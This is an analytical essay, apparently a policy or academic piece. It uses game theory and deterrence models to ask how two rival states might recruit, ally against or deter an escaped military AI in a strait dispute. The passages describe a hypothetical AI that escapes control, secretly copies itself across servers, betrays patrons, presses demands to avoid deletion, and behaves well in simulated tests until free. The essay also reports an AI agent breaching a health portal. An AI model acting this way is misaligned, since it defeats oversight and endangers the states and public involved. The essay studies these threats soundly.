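A patron can test an AI in a way it cannot test a rebel leader, by putting a copy of it in a simulated war and seeing whether the copy turns on its sponsor. This test would be very useful if the AI could not tell the simulation from a real war, but an AI that could tell might behave well until it was free.

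### The recruitment game

A simple game shows how much a state's best choice depends on *q*, the chance that the AI turns on its patron. Each state chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to bid for the AI's help or refuse to deal with it. The numbers are illustrative and measure each outcome's value to a state. If both refuse, each gets 3. If only one bids, it gets 5 for its advantage over the other, minus an expected loss of 10*q* from betrayal, and the other gets 0. If both bid, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 3 minus the same expected loss.

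| | Rival state refuses | Rival state bids |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − 10*q* |
| **Home state bids** | 5 − 10*q*, 0 | 3 − 10*q*, 3 − 10*q* |

If the other state refuses, bidding is better when 5 − 10*q* is more than 3, that is, when *q* is below 0.2. If the other state bids, bidding is better when 3 − 10*q* is more than 0, that is, when *q* is below 0.3. These two thresholds give three cases.

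When there is some risk of betrayal but *q* is below 0.2, bidding is better whatever the other state does. If *q* is 0.1, a state that bids gets 4 instead of 3 if the other refuses, and 2 instead of 0 if the other bids. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states bid and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refused.

When *q* is between 0.2 and 0.3, the game is a stag hunt, with mutual refusal in place of the joint hunt. If *q* is 0.25, for example, a state whose rival refuses gets 3 by refusing too and 2.5 by recruiting the AI. If its rival bids, it gets 0 by refusing and 0.5 by bidding too. It should therefore refuse if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to refuse.

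Above 0.3, refusing is better whatever the other state does. A state that sees its rival about to recruit the AI can let the rival make that mistake.

If both states know that the AI is very likely to betray them, neither recruits it. But neither state knows *q*. Suppose the true figure is 0.35 but the rival's intelligence service estimates 0.15. The rival bids for an advantage that it expects to be worth 3.5 but is really worth 1.5, half of what it would have had if both states had refused. The state that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to recruit the AI. The game also covers only a single choice, and repeated play could change the result.

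### When refusing gives no protection

The reassuring result above 0.3 assumes that a betrayal hurts only states that dealt with the AI, which may well be wrong. An AI that has just overpowered the rival, seized its data centres and perhaps taken some of its missiles is unlikely to leave the home state alone. Suppose instead that a state that refuses also loses 10*q* when the other recruits, with the rest of the game unchanged.

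| | Rival state refuses | Rival state bids |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state refuses** | 3, 3 | −10*q*, 5 − 10*q* |
| **Home state bids** | 5 − 10*q*, −10*q* | 3 − 10*q*, 3 − 10*q* |

If the other state bids, the choice is now between 3 − 10*q* for bidding and −10*q* for refusing. Bidding is better by 3 for any *q*, because the expected loss is the same either way. Refusing is therefore never a dominant strategy. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below 0.2, but it is a stag hunt at every higher value, including *q* = 1, where betrayal is certain.

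The next table gives the least confidence a state needs that the other will refuse before it should refuse too.

| Chance of betrayal (*q*) | If only patrons bear the loss | If both states bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never refuse | Never refuse |
| 0.25 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.5 | Always refuse | 50% |
| 0.9 | Always refuse | 30% |

With a *q* of 0.5, a state that is sure its rival will recruit the AI expects to lose 2 by bidding and 5 by refusing. It therefore bids for the AI, even though it expects the AI to do it more harm than good.

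Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The paper is about building an AI and not about recruiting one, but the structure is close. Let *V* be the value of the AI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe and *D* the damage to each state if it isn't. In the simplest version, the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first expects

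*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the state that waits and sees its rival deploy expects

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

The damage term is in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large the catastrophe. A state expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys an AI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

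Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would do damage of 100. The thresholds are then 20 and 120. If the AI is worth 100, the state that deploys it expects to lose 10, and a state that lets its rival deploy first expects to lose 50. Raising the damage to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to 1,020 but leaves the lower one at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without making either state less willing to deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make striking less attractive.

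The result follows from Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Neither state can therefore compare deploying with a world in which nobody does. In the illustration, that world would be worth 0 to each state, which is better than losing 10. The recruitment game allows both states to refuse, so the danger of betrayal does matter there. As the table shows, when betrayal is more likely, a state can refuse with less confidence that its rival will also refuse. The danger makes no difference only to a state that is certain its rival will bid.

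Two other models leave room for restraint. Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that before a race begins, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the competition worse, but adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. These results differ from Tan's mostly in whether the other state can still be expected to hold back, which in the strait may depend on whether the rival has already started talking to the AI.

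Refusing might also give more protection than it does in either Tan's model or the second version of the recruitment game. In both, the shared danger is the same whether one state acts or two. But an AI with two patrons gets two sets of data centres, and perhaps a better chance of overpowering both states. Suppose the chance of betrayal is 0.4 with one patron and 0.8 with two. A state whose rival has already bid then expects to lose 5 by joining in and 4 by staying out, so it does better to stay out. In this game, refusing is the better reply whenever a second patron would raise the chance of betrayal by more than 0.3.

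Overconfidence, by contrast, encourages a state to deploy. Tan shows that a state that thinks its safety measures are better than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, since it believes it is saving everyone from the rival's mistakes. In the illustration with damage of 100, a state that puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 would deploy however little the AI was worth, and greater damage would strengthen its reason to do so. The rival in the strait could easily think this way after watching the home state lose control of the AI, though it should remember that the home state had presumably trusted its own safeguards too.

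Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make each state put up collateral that it loses if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate. For a state to take full account of the harm to both sides, the collateral would have to be twice the damage that a catastrophe would do to each, which Tan accepts is impossible when the damage is global ruin. The other is to share the gains. With the illustrative figures, guaranteeing the slower state about 45% of them would be enough. That could work for medicines or cheap electricity, but a state that recruits its rival's AI to take control of the strait can hardly share the gains with the rival, because they come from the rival's defeat.

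## The view that the states will unite against the AI

On this view, the two states will stop bidding for the AI's support once they see it as a greater danger than each other. They would still disagree about the strait, but they could put off that dispute. Bitter enemies have fought on the same side before, and the American and Chinese governments have made a few modest agreements about AI since 2024.

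### Allying against the greatest danger

An old idea in the study of international politics is that states ally against whichever of them is strongest. The American political scientist Stephen Walt revised it in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), a study of the Middle East from 1955 to 1979, arguing that states ally against whoever threatens them most. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total resources, how close it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive it seems. After 1945 the United States was the strongest country in the world, yet most of Western Europe allied with it against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but had an army in the middle of Germany.

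Being weak would therefore not be enough to protect the AI. In the earlier example it was by far the weakest of the three, so if strength alone mattered, the rival would worry about the home state instead. But Walt's other factors make the AI look more threatening. It has copies in several countries, so it is close to everyone, and its drones and cyber tools are well suited to attack.

The AI's intentions are harder to judge. Each state knows roughly what the other wants, because they have argued about the strait for years, but neither knows what the AI wants. A government might find this uncertainty more alarming than open hostility, or it might take comfort from the AI's offer to leave shipping alone. By keeping its word about shipping and asking for very little, the AI may make itself look less dangerous than a neighbour with an invasion fleet, even while it secretly copies itself onto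 more servers.

A common front requires both states to fear the AI more than they fear each other, and they may not reach that judgement at the same time. The AI has already disabled the rival's radars, while the home state has lost boats and secrets but may still hope to get the AI back.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would give both states a reason for restraint. They examine a race between the United States and its rivals, particularly China, to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They start from the assumptions of those who want America to race, namely that an ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

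Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects an ASI to give a state a decisive military advantage must also take seriously the danger of losing control of it. An ASI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would endanger the state that built it if that state lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, because otherwise other states could catch up or intervene. In theory, the risk of losing control is highest when improvement is that fast, and a race leaves less time to prepare for it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is. They also expect a race to tempt the state that is behind to attack its rival's data centres before the ASI is finished.

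Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it believes the other will. Tan's "suicide region", from the previous section, describes what happens once that trust is gone. Katzke and Futerman think states could maintain trust by checking on each other, because an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy.

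Their argument is about whether to build a dangerous AI, so it only partly fits an AI that has already escaped. It does apply to recruitment in one respect, since the more an AI's help is worth, the more damage its betrayal could do. But the AI in the strait is far from superintelligent, so a state could reasonably hope to profit from its help and survive its betrayal. The states may then be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Secret help for the AI would also be harder to detect than an ASI project, which would need huge data centres. A state might only have to leave some rented servers running.

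The argument also depends on both governments putting survival first. A government that badly wants the strait may accept a risk to its survival that a government more content with the status quo would refuse.

### How long it took in the Second World War

*Tripolarity and the Second World War* (1993), by the political scientist Randall Schweller, centres on that difference in ambition. Schweller argues that the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany were the world's three poles just before and during the war. He counts a state as a pole if it had more than half the military capability of the strongest state, which excludes Britain, France and Japan despite their importance. He also separates states that are satisfied with what they have from those that want more, and in a 1994 article he criticises Walt for paying too little attention to states that join an alliance for what they can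 gain.

Germany and the Soviet Union were the first two poles to combine. In August 1939 they signed a non-aggression pact with a secret agreement to divide Eastern Europe. Stalin gained eastern Poland and could hope that Germany, France and Britain would exhaust one another in the west. Instead, France fell within six weeks in 1940. The Soviet Union kept sending Germany oil and grain until Germany invaded it in June 1941. The American government had warned the Soviet ambassador in March, but Stalin dismissed this and many other warnings, partly because he suspected a plot to drag him into the war.

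The United States began sending the Soviet Union supplies after the German invasion, but joined the fighting only in December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on the United States. By then the German army had nearly reached Moscow. Two poles had combined against the third, but only after more than two years of war, when it had already invaded one of them and declared war on the other.

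The case still gives this view some support, because the American and Soviet governments had distrusted each other since 1917 and their alliance held until Germany surrendered. But the Soviet Union could survive finding allies late because it had an enormous territory and moved many of its factories east. If an AI were spreading through a country's power stations and telephone networks, the country might not have six months to find an ally. The pact of 1939 also closely resembles recruitment, since Stalin got an immediate gain from a partner he had reason to fear and expected the fighting to weaken everyone else.

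### Leaving the work to the other state

Even two states that agree about the danger may each want the other to deal with it. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder call this buck-passing in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). They argue that in the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union expected defenders to hold out, so each thought it could safely let another state fight first. In 1914 governments had expected attackers to win quickly, so they rushed to support their allies because they might soon have to face the enemy alone if an ally collapsed.

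Christensen and Snyder were explaining alliances among several European powers, but their reasoning suggests that whether the two states unite depends a lot on how fast they think the AI can win. If the rival expects the AI to cripple the home state within days, the rival should help immediately. If it expects the struggle to last for months, it can wait and let the home state do the fighting. It also has an excuse for waiting, since the home state built the AI.

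Suppose that getting rid of the AI is worth 10 to each state. Either can do it alone at a cost of 6, or they can do it together at a cost of 3 each. (These figures, and the variations below, are illustrative.)

| | Rival state attacks the AI | Rival state waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state attacks the AI** | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| **Home state waits** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

Each state would rather attack alone than leave the AI at large, but it would much rather the other state attacked. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each attacks with probability 4/7. Both states then wait (3/7)² of the time, or about 18%, although either could have solved the problem alone.

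Their rivalry makes this worse, because attacking the AI weakens a state's control of the strait. If a state that attacks alone loses a further 2 and the other gains 2, each state's probability of attacking falls to 2/7, and neither attacks about 51% of the time.

Now suppose that the AI has grown until only a joint attack will work, and that attacking lowers a state's payoff by 6. A successful joint attack gives each state a net payoff of 4, a lone attack gives the attacker −6, and waiting gives 0. Neither state can leave the attack to the other any more, because neither can succeed alone. The game has become a stag hunt, and each state should attack if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. So the AI's growth can remove one obstacle to the states uniting, but by then attacking is more damaging to each of them, and a state that wrongly expects the other to join loses more.

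### What the United States and China have agreed

The nearest thing to a real test of this view is what the American and Chinese governments have done about AI so far. Neither faces an escaped military AI, so their agreements can show only how much they are willing to do before one escapes.

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, adds that they agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Geneva talks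 lapsed after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn 2026 meetings, calls the nuclear statement the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

President Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House gave much the same account but now calls the technology "super intelligence". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

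The channel still seemed unfinished two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, released on 11 November. He said the two governments were developing a way to promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their own models, and planned to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He gave no starting date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

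Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it.

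The leaders' own comments were vaguer. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that some minimal safeguards would be good and that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

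The leaders talked about AI in November, but this was separate from the dialogue between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of that dialogue would take place on the 27th. It is still unclear whether that round went ahead or whether the officials agreed on anything.

### How China describes an AI out of control

Balance-of-threat theory predicts a common front only if both governments take the danger from AI seriously. The Chinese government has acknowledged this danger in writing since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by Prothom Alo, describes two official safety frameworks. The first, from September 2024, states that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that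 this could follow a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence, and makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

A third version came out in September 2026. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg opinion column reprinted in The Korea Times, it warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that could exceed human control. The Chinese government published this version in English too, which the columnist takes as a sign that it wanted Western readers. More practical rules came in May 2026, when China's internet regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

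These documents describe something very like the AI in the strait, but they are mostly about what China's own developers should do. Beijing might worry about an American AI for a different reason. China's state security minister has named particular American models as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Bessent says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Each government's fear of AI is partly a fear of the other country's AI, and that fear is as likely to intensify the rivalry as to suspend it.

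### A first step or a thin line

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, thinks countries should be able to cooperate to prevent an AI takeover because none of them wants one. He told CCTV News that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other on most things in the 1950s but could cooperate to prevent a nuclear war, because neither wanted one.

The incident channel is a plausible place to begin, because two states can hardly unite against an AI if one of them does not know it has escaped. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. With a working channel, the home state in the strait could at least tell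 the rival that its boats had stopped obeying orders, though the rival would still have to decide whether to believe it. A Chinese expert whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", but she would go further than a channel and have the two countries rehearse AI emergencies in joint or parallel exercises.

The less hopeful reading is that the channel does little more than let two competitors notify each other. Nothing announced so far obliges either state to help the other against an escaped AI, or to refuse its offers. The understanding on military decisions concerns how each state uses its own weapons, which could make an escape less likely, but it does not cover what the two would do after one. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips,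 including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

Even a working channel can go unused. According to the Korea Times column, when the Pentagon tried a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the call. The home state may also hesitate to report that its AI has escaped, because the report would tell its rival that some of the home state's fleet is out of action, just when that information is most useful.

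It may also not find out in time. In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government health portal. Australia's state broadcaster reported that OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September. The warning took nearly three months even though Australia's government was friendly and there was no war. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules making their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country alerts the other.

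The second reading fits the evidence better so far, because two competitors would want a channel like this even if they never intended to join forces. A promise by each state to shut down any servers on its territory that an escaped AI was using, whichever country had built the AI, would be much stronger evidence of a common front. Such a promise would be difficult to enforce, and neither government has announced anything like it.

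## The view that the three can deter one another

On this view, none of the three needs an ally. The rival leaves the strait alone because the home state might fight for it. Both states leave the AI alone because its drones could harm them, and the AI leaves shipping alone because both navies could attack it. The peace would be uneasy, but neither state would have to trust its old enemy or the escaped AI.

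Adding a third party to a standoff increases the kinds of problem from one to four, according to *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence* (Astorino-Courtois, 2021), a report for the command that runs America's nuclear forces. The four kinds differ in whose interests clash, what part each party wants to play and how much each cares about the result. The report's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Russia might have no interest in it, might watch for a chance to benefit, or might be in a separate dispute with the United States at the same time. In the last case, the United States would also have to keep Russia and China from coordinating.

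The AI in the strait could easily be the party that watches for a chance to profit. Zagare models such a party in his Double Deterrence Game, published in journal form as *Two Against One* (2024). He thinks existing theory can handle two challengers that are in separate disputes or that act as one, so his game covers only challengers that act independently in the same dispute.

### How the Double Deterrence Game works

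A simplified version of this game appeared earlier, in which the home state defends the strait, the rival is the first challenger and the AI is the second. "First" and "second" refer only to the order in which they move, so the second challenger may be the stronger one. The full game has six decision points and seven possible outcomes, which are in bold.

| Point | Who chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
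| 1 | Rival | Do nothing (**status quo**), or demand the strait (go to 2) |
| 2 | Home state | Give in (go to 3), or resist (go to 4) |
| 3 | AI | Ask for nothing (**rival wins**), or make its own demand (go to 5) |
| 4 | Rival | Back down (**home state wins**), or press on (go to 6) |
| 5 | Home state | Give in again (**rival and AI both win**), or resist (**war with the AI**, after the rival has won) |
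| 6 | AI | Stay out (**war with the rival**), or join in (**war with both**) |

The result depends on how each party ranks these outcomes. Zagare sorts defenders into four types. A staunch or semi-staunch defender would rather fight both challengers than give in to the first, while a submissive or semi-submissive one would rather give in. The "semi" types do the opposite if the second challenger makes a demand after the first has won, so a semi-staunch defender gives in and a semi-submissive one fights.

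The first challenger can be hesitant, determined or cautious. If the defender resists, a hesitant challenger backs down, a determined one presses on, and a cautious one presses on only if it expects the second challenger to join in.

Second challengers differ in two ways. If the first challenger has already won, a persistent second challenger would fight the defender alone for a gain of its own, while a restrained one would rather go without. If a war is under way, an opportunistic second challenger would join in, while a reluctant one would stay out. Zagare assumes that a persistent challenger is also opportunistic, which leaves three combinations. With four types of defender and three types of each challenger, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible games.

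### Why a weak home state can still keep the peace

Zagare analyzes a game that looks bad for the defender. The home state is submissive, and the AI is persistent and opportunistic, but the rival is hesitant. The table gives his rankings of the outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones, and adds a column for a cautious rival.

| Outcome | Home state | AI | Hesitant rival | Cautious rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
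| Status quo | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Home state wins | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rival wins | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival and AI both win | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| War with the AI | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| War with the rival | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| War with both | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Backward induction starts with the last choices. At point 5, the home state gives in to the AI, because losing to both (4) is better for it than fighting the AI (3). At point 6, the AI would join a war (3) rather than stay out (1). At point 3, the AI would make its own demand, knowing that the home state will give in.

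At point 4, a hesitant rival would back down even with the AI's help, because backing down is worth 3 to it and war is worth 2. At point 2, the home state would therefore resist, since it expects 6 from resisting and 4 from giving in. The rival foresees this at point 1 and does nothing, because it prefers the status quo (4) to making a demand and backing down (3). Peace holds even though the home state doesn't want to fight anyone and the AI is eager to exploit a crisis.

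If the rival is cautious, it presses on at point 4, because it prefers a war alongside the AI (3) to backing down (2). The home state now expects 1 from resisting and 4 from giving in, so it gives in, first to the rival and then to the AI. The rival gets 5 instead of 4 by making its demand, so the status quo fails.

If the AI is restrained and reluctant, the status quo holds, as in the simplified version. A cautious rival would rather back down (2) than fight alone (1), so it never makes its demand.

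### When the AI makes the first demand

The AI and the rival can also swap roles. Suppose the AI wants one of the home state's data centres and will press a demand for it only if it expects the rival's navy to join in. If the rival is opportunistic, a submissive home state gives up the data centre and then the strait. If the rival is restrained and reluctant, the AI makes no demand.

This version may be easier for the home state to manage, because it has more experience influencing governments than influencing AIs. It can warn its rival that a war would destroy the rival's fleet, or that the rival could be the AI's next target. In the first version, the home state has to persuade the AI to stay out, and may have little idea how.

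But the AI may not be cautious. If it expects the home state to delete it after it backs down, it has a strong reason to press on even without the rival's help. Only a willingness to fight can deter an AI that is determined in this way. The home state might keep the AI cautious by promising to leave it running after a failed demand, if the AI believed the promise.

In both versions, only the home state tries to deter anyone. For all three to deter one another, the rival and the AI must each be able to deter the other two as well. That makes six threats, and one play of the game covers two of them.

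*Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, gives a reason to expect that the three will find it difficult to deter one another. In the theory that Zagare developed with the mathematician Marc Kilgour, peace is more stable when only one side wants to change the status quo than when both do. The review also cites evidence that settlements imposed by a winner last longer than negotiated ones, which fits the theory if the loser wants change and the winner is satisfied. Zagare told Astorino-Courtois that "things get dicier as dissatisfaction spreads", and in the strait all three parties may want change.

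### How much the second challenger matters

Zagare finds that when everyone knows everyone else's preferences, the second challenger's type makes a significant difference in only 4 of the 36 games. On his rankings, these seem to be the games with a cautious first challenger, either of the two defenders that would give in to it, and either of the two opportunistic second challengers. The status quo fails in those four games and in the six where a determined first challenger faces a defender that would give in, whatever the second challenger's type, and it holds in the other 26.

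Zagare concludes that the defender should concentrate on the first challenger, because the second gets no opening if the first makes no demand. He writes that this conclusion surprised him at first but seems obvious in retrospect.

The count of 4 in 36 may understate the AI's importance, because the games are not equally likely. If the home state has lost much of its fleet to the AI, and the rival will fight only if the AI helps, the contest over the strait is one of the six games that combine a cautious rival with a home state that would give in. The AI decides the result in all six. Zagare accepts that the second challenger deserves more attention if cautious first challengers are especially common.

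The AI's type can also affect how much the home state loses after deterrence fails. Suppose a semi-submissive home state has given up the strait. A restrained AI then demands nothing, because it knows the home state would fight it. A persistent AI makes its demand anyway, and the home state goes to war with it.

To follow Zagare's advice, the home state also has to know which challenger is the first, or it may concentrate on the wrong one. In the original crisis, the AI has already taken the boats and may have attacked the radars, so it could be either the first challenger or a bystander to a dispute between the states.

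### Uncertainty and the middle range

In reality, neither state can be sure whether the other would fight. Zagare studies this uncertainty by temporarily removing the second challenger. The rival may be hesitant or determined, the home state may be staunch or submissive, and each can only estimate the other's type. He looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes the best choice given its beliefs and revises those beliefs after seeing what the others do.

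If the home state is very likely to be staunch, the rival makes no demand, whether it is hesitant or determined. If the home state is very likely to be submissive, a rival that is probably hesitant sometimes bluffs, but the status quo usually survives. A rival that is probably determined always makes a demand of such a state and usually gets what it wants without a war. One of Zagare's examples of a defender in that position is the United States, which did not resist when Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

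Between these extremes, each party's behaviour reveals its type. A determined rival makes a demand, while a hesitant one does not. A staunch home state resists the demand, while a submissive one gives in. War breaks out when a determined rival faces a staunch home state.

Another equilibrium, in which nobody challenges the status quo, can exist alongside the more dangerous ones whenever the home state's threat is too weak to deter by itself. It requires the rival to believe that even a submissive home state would probably resist. Such a state would resist only if it thought the rival was likely to back down. Zagare suggests that Mao may have been encouraging a belief like the rival's when he called the United States a paper tiger. If the Americans thought China considered them weak, they would expect it to resist.

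Zagare then brings back the second challenger and finds that it matters most in the middle range, where a cautious rival may or may not be deterred. To see why, suppose the rival values the status quo at 6, an unopposed seizure of the strait at 10, a war alongside the AI at 4, backing down at 0 and a war alone at −4. The table gives the value to the rival of making a demand.

| Chance that the home state resists | If the AI is sure to stay out | If the AI is sure to join in |
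|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 70% | 3 | 5.8 |

At 30%, the rival makes a demand whatever it expects from the AI, because both figures are above 6. At 70%, it never does. At 50%, it makes a demand only if it thinks the AI is at least 75% likely to join in, so a small change in that estimate can start or prevent a crisis.

If the first challenger is growing stronger or the defender weaker, Zagare expects this danger just before or after the two become equal in strength. An AI that escapes with part of the home state's fleet could push the two states towards equality in a day.

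The home state might respond by threatening a more destructive war. Zagare finds that raising the threatened destruction stops helping beyond a certain point, because a hesitant challenger already has enough reason to avoid war. He also advises against clever tactics in a crisis. The political scientist Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests in a region are a better predictor of whether its threats will deter than the tactics it uses to make them look firm. The home state's interest in the strait is plain to everyone, but an AI has no trade or population there, so the states have less evidence for judging whether it would fight.

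### A danger that neither state controls

Older deterrence theory offers another way for three armed parties to stay at peace. If a nuclear war would be the worst outcome for both sides, neither can credibly threaten to start one. Schelling argued that a state can instead threaten to raise the risk of a war that nobody chooses, by making the situation more dangerous and leaving it to chance whether war breaks out.

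*Deterrence theory* questions whether the risk of an accidental war can deter anyone. The usual historical example for this idea is the First World War, but the review cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that there is little evidence of events slipping out of control in 1914. If governments chose that war deliberately, it is weak evidence for the idea.

An armed AI that neither state commands might make the risk of escalation more real. If each state thinks that moving warships into the strait could set off the AI's drones, both have a reason to keep their ships in port, and neither has to threaten the other. This works only if holding back makes an attack by the AI less likely. If the AI might attack regardless of what they do, holding back gains them nothing, and each may prefer to attack the AI first.

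### What the game leaves out

Zagare calls his conclusions highly contingent. He assumes that the two challengers act independently, but before making its demand, a rival could ask the AI whether it would join in. He also assumes that every threat is capable, so each challenger prefers the status quo to war. An AI that expected the home state to hunt it down anyway might not prefer the status quo. He says he doesn't know whether his results would hold if a staunch defender were willing to fight one challenger but not two.

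The rival and the AI never fight each other in the game either. At each of its decision points, the AI can only make trouble for the home state or leave it alone. It can't defend the home state or attack the rival, and neither state can offer it anything in return for its support or neutrality. The game therefore can't test whether the AI would switch sides. It shows how a party's expected behaviour affects a crisis, but not how the other two might make competing offers to change that behaviour.

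Payments could make deterrence harder. *The Assassin and the Donor as third players* adds a donor to a two-party deterrence game, and the donor rewards a challenger that backs down. Challengers that plan to back down and collect the reward are more likely to start a crisis than those that plan to fight. If the rival wanted to keep the strait's shipping lanes open and paid the AI to call off an attack on the home state, the AI would have a reason to threaten another the following month.

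AFSTRAT A5's *Asymmetric Core*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, goes further. It claims that adding regional nuclear players to three major powers empties the core, making stability everywhere at once impossible. But an empty core only means that a better offer can always undo any deal, and that can happen without fighting.

### Choosing whom to attack

In Zagare's game, the challengers already know their opponents. Quackenbush (2006), in *Not Only Whether but Whom*, lets the challenger choose its opponent. His game has a challenger and two allies, a defender and a protégé, and either ally may fail to help the other. It combines direct deterrence, where a state protects itself, with extended deterrence, where it protects another.

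Quackenbush finds that deterrence works best when the alliance is reliable, and that if one ally is more reliable than the other, the challenger attacks the more reliable one, because the less reliable ally is more likely to stay out.

Suppose the two states have agreed to defend each other against the AI. The AI thinks the home state would certainly help the rival, but that the rival is only 30% likely to help the home state. If it attacks the rival, it will face both states. If it attacks the home state, there is a 70% chance that it will face only one, so the home state suffers for being the better ally. (The figures are illustrative.)

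Neither state therefore wants to be the more reliable partner. This can weaken a common front, because each may hold back its commitment until it sees the other's, leaving both unreliable. Equal and public commitments would help. By the same logic, if the rival has recruited the AI, a home state that wanted to break up their partnership without fighting both would attack whichever was more loyal to the other.

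### Choosing whom to join

Robert Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) models a third party's choice of whether to join a war already under way between two others, and on which side. Each of the two must decide how long to hold out without knowing how long the other can. The third party cares who wins and, if it joins, wants to be on the winning side. It may also gain or lose while the fighting lasts.

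Powell finds a "boomerang" effect, which tends to make it hard to predict which side the third party will join and makes coalitions unstable over time. In the strait, for example, expectations could reverse themselves if everyone expected the AI to join the rival. A weak home state would probably give up, so one that kept fighting would probably be stronger than it had looked. An AI that wants to be on the winning side might then prefer the home state.

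This is a problem for deterrence in the middle range, where a cautious rival needs a good estimate of what the AI will do, because the estimate may be out of date within days of the first shot. A rival that understands this may be less willing to count on the AI's help, but one that doesn't may start a war expecting help it won't get.

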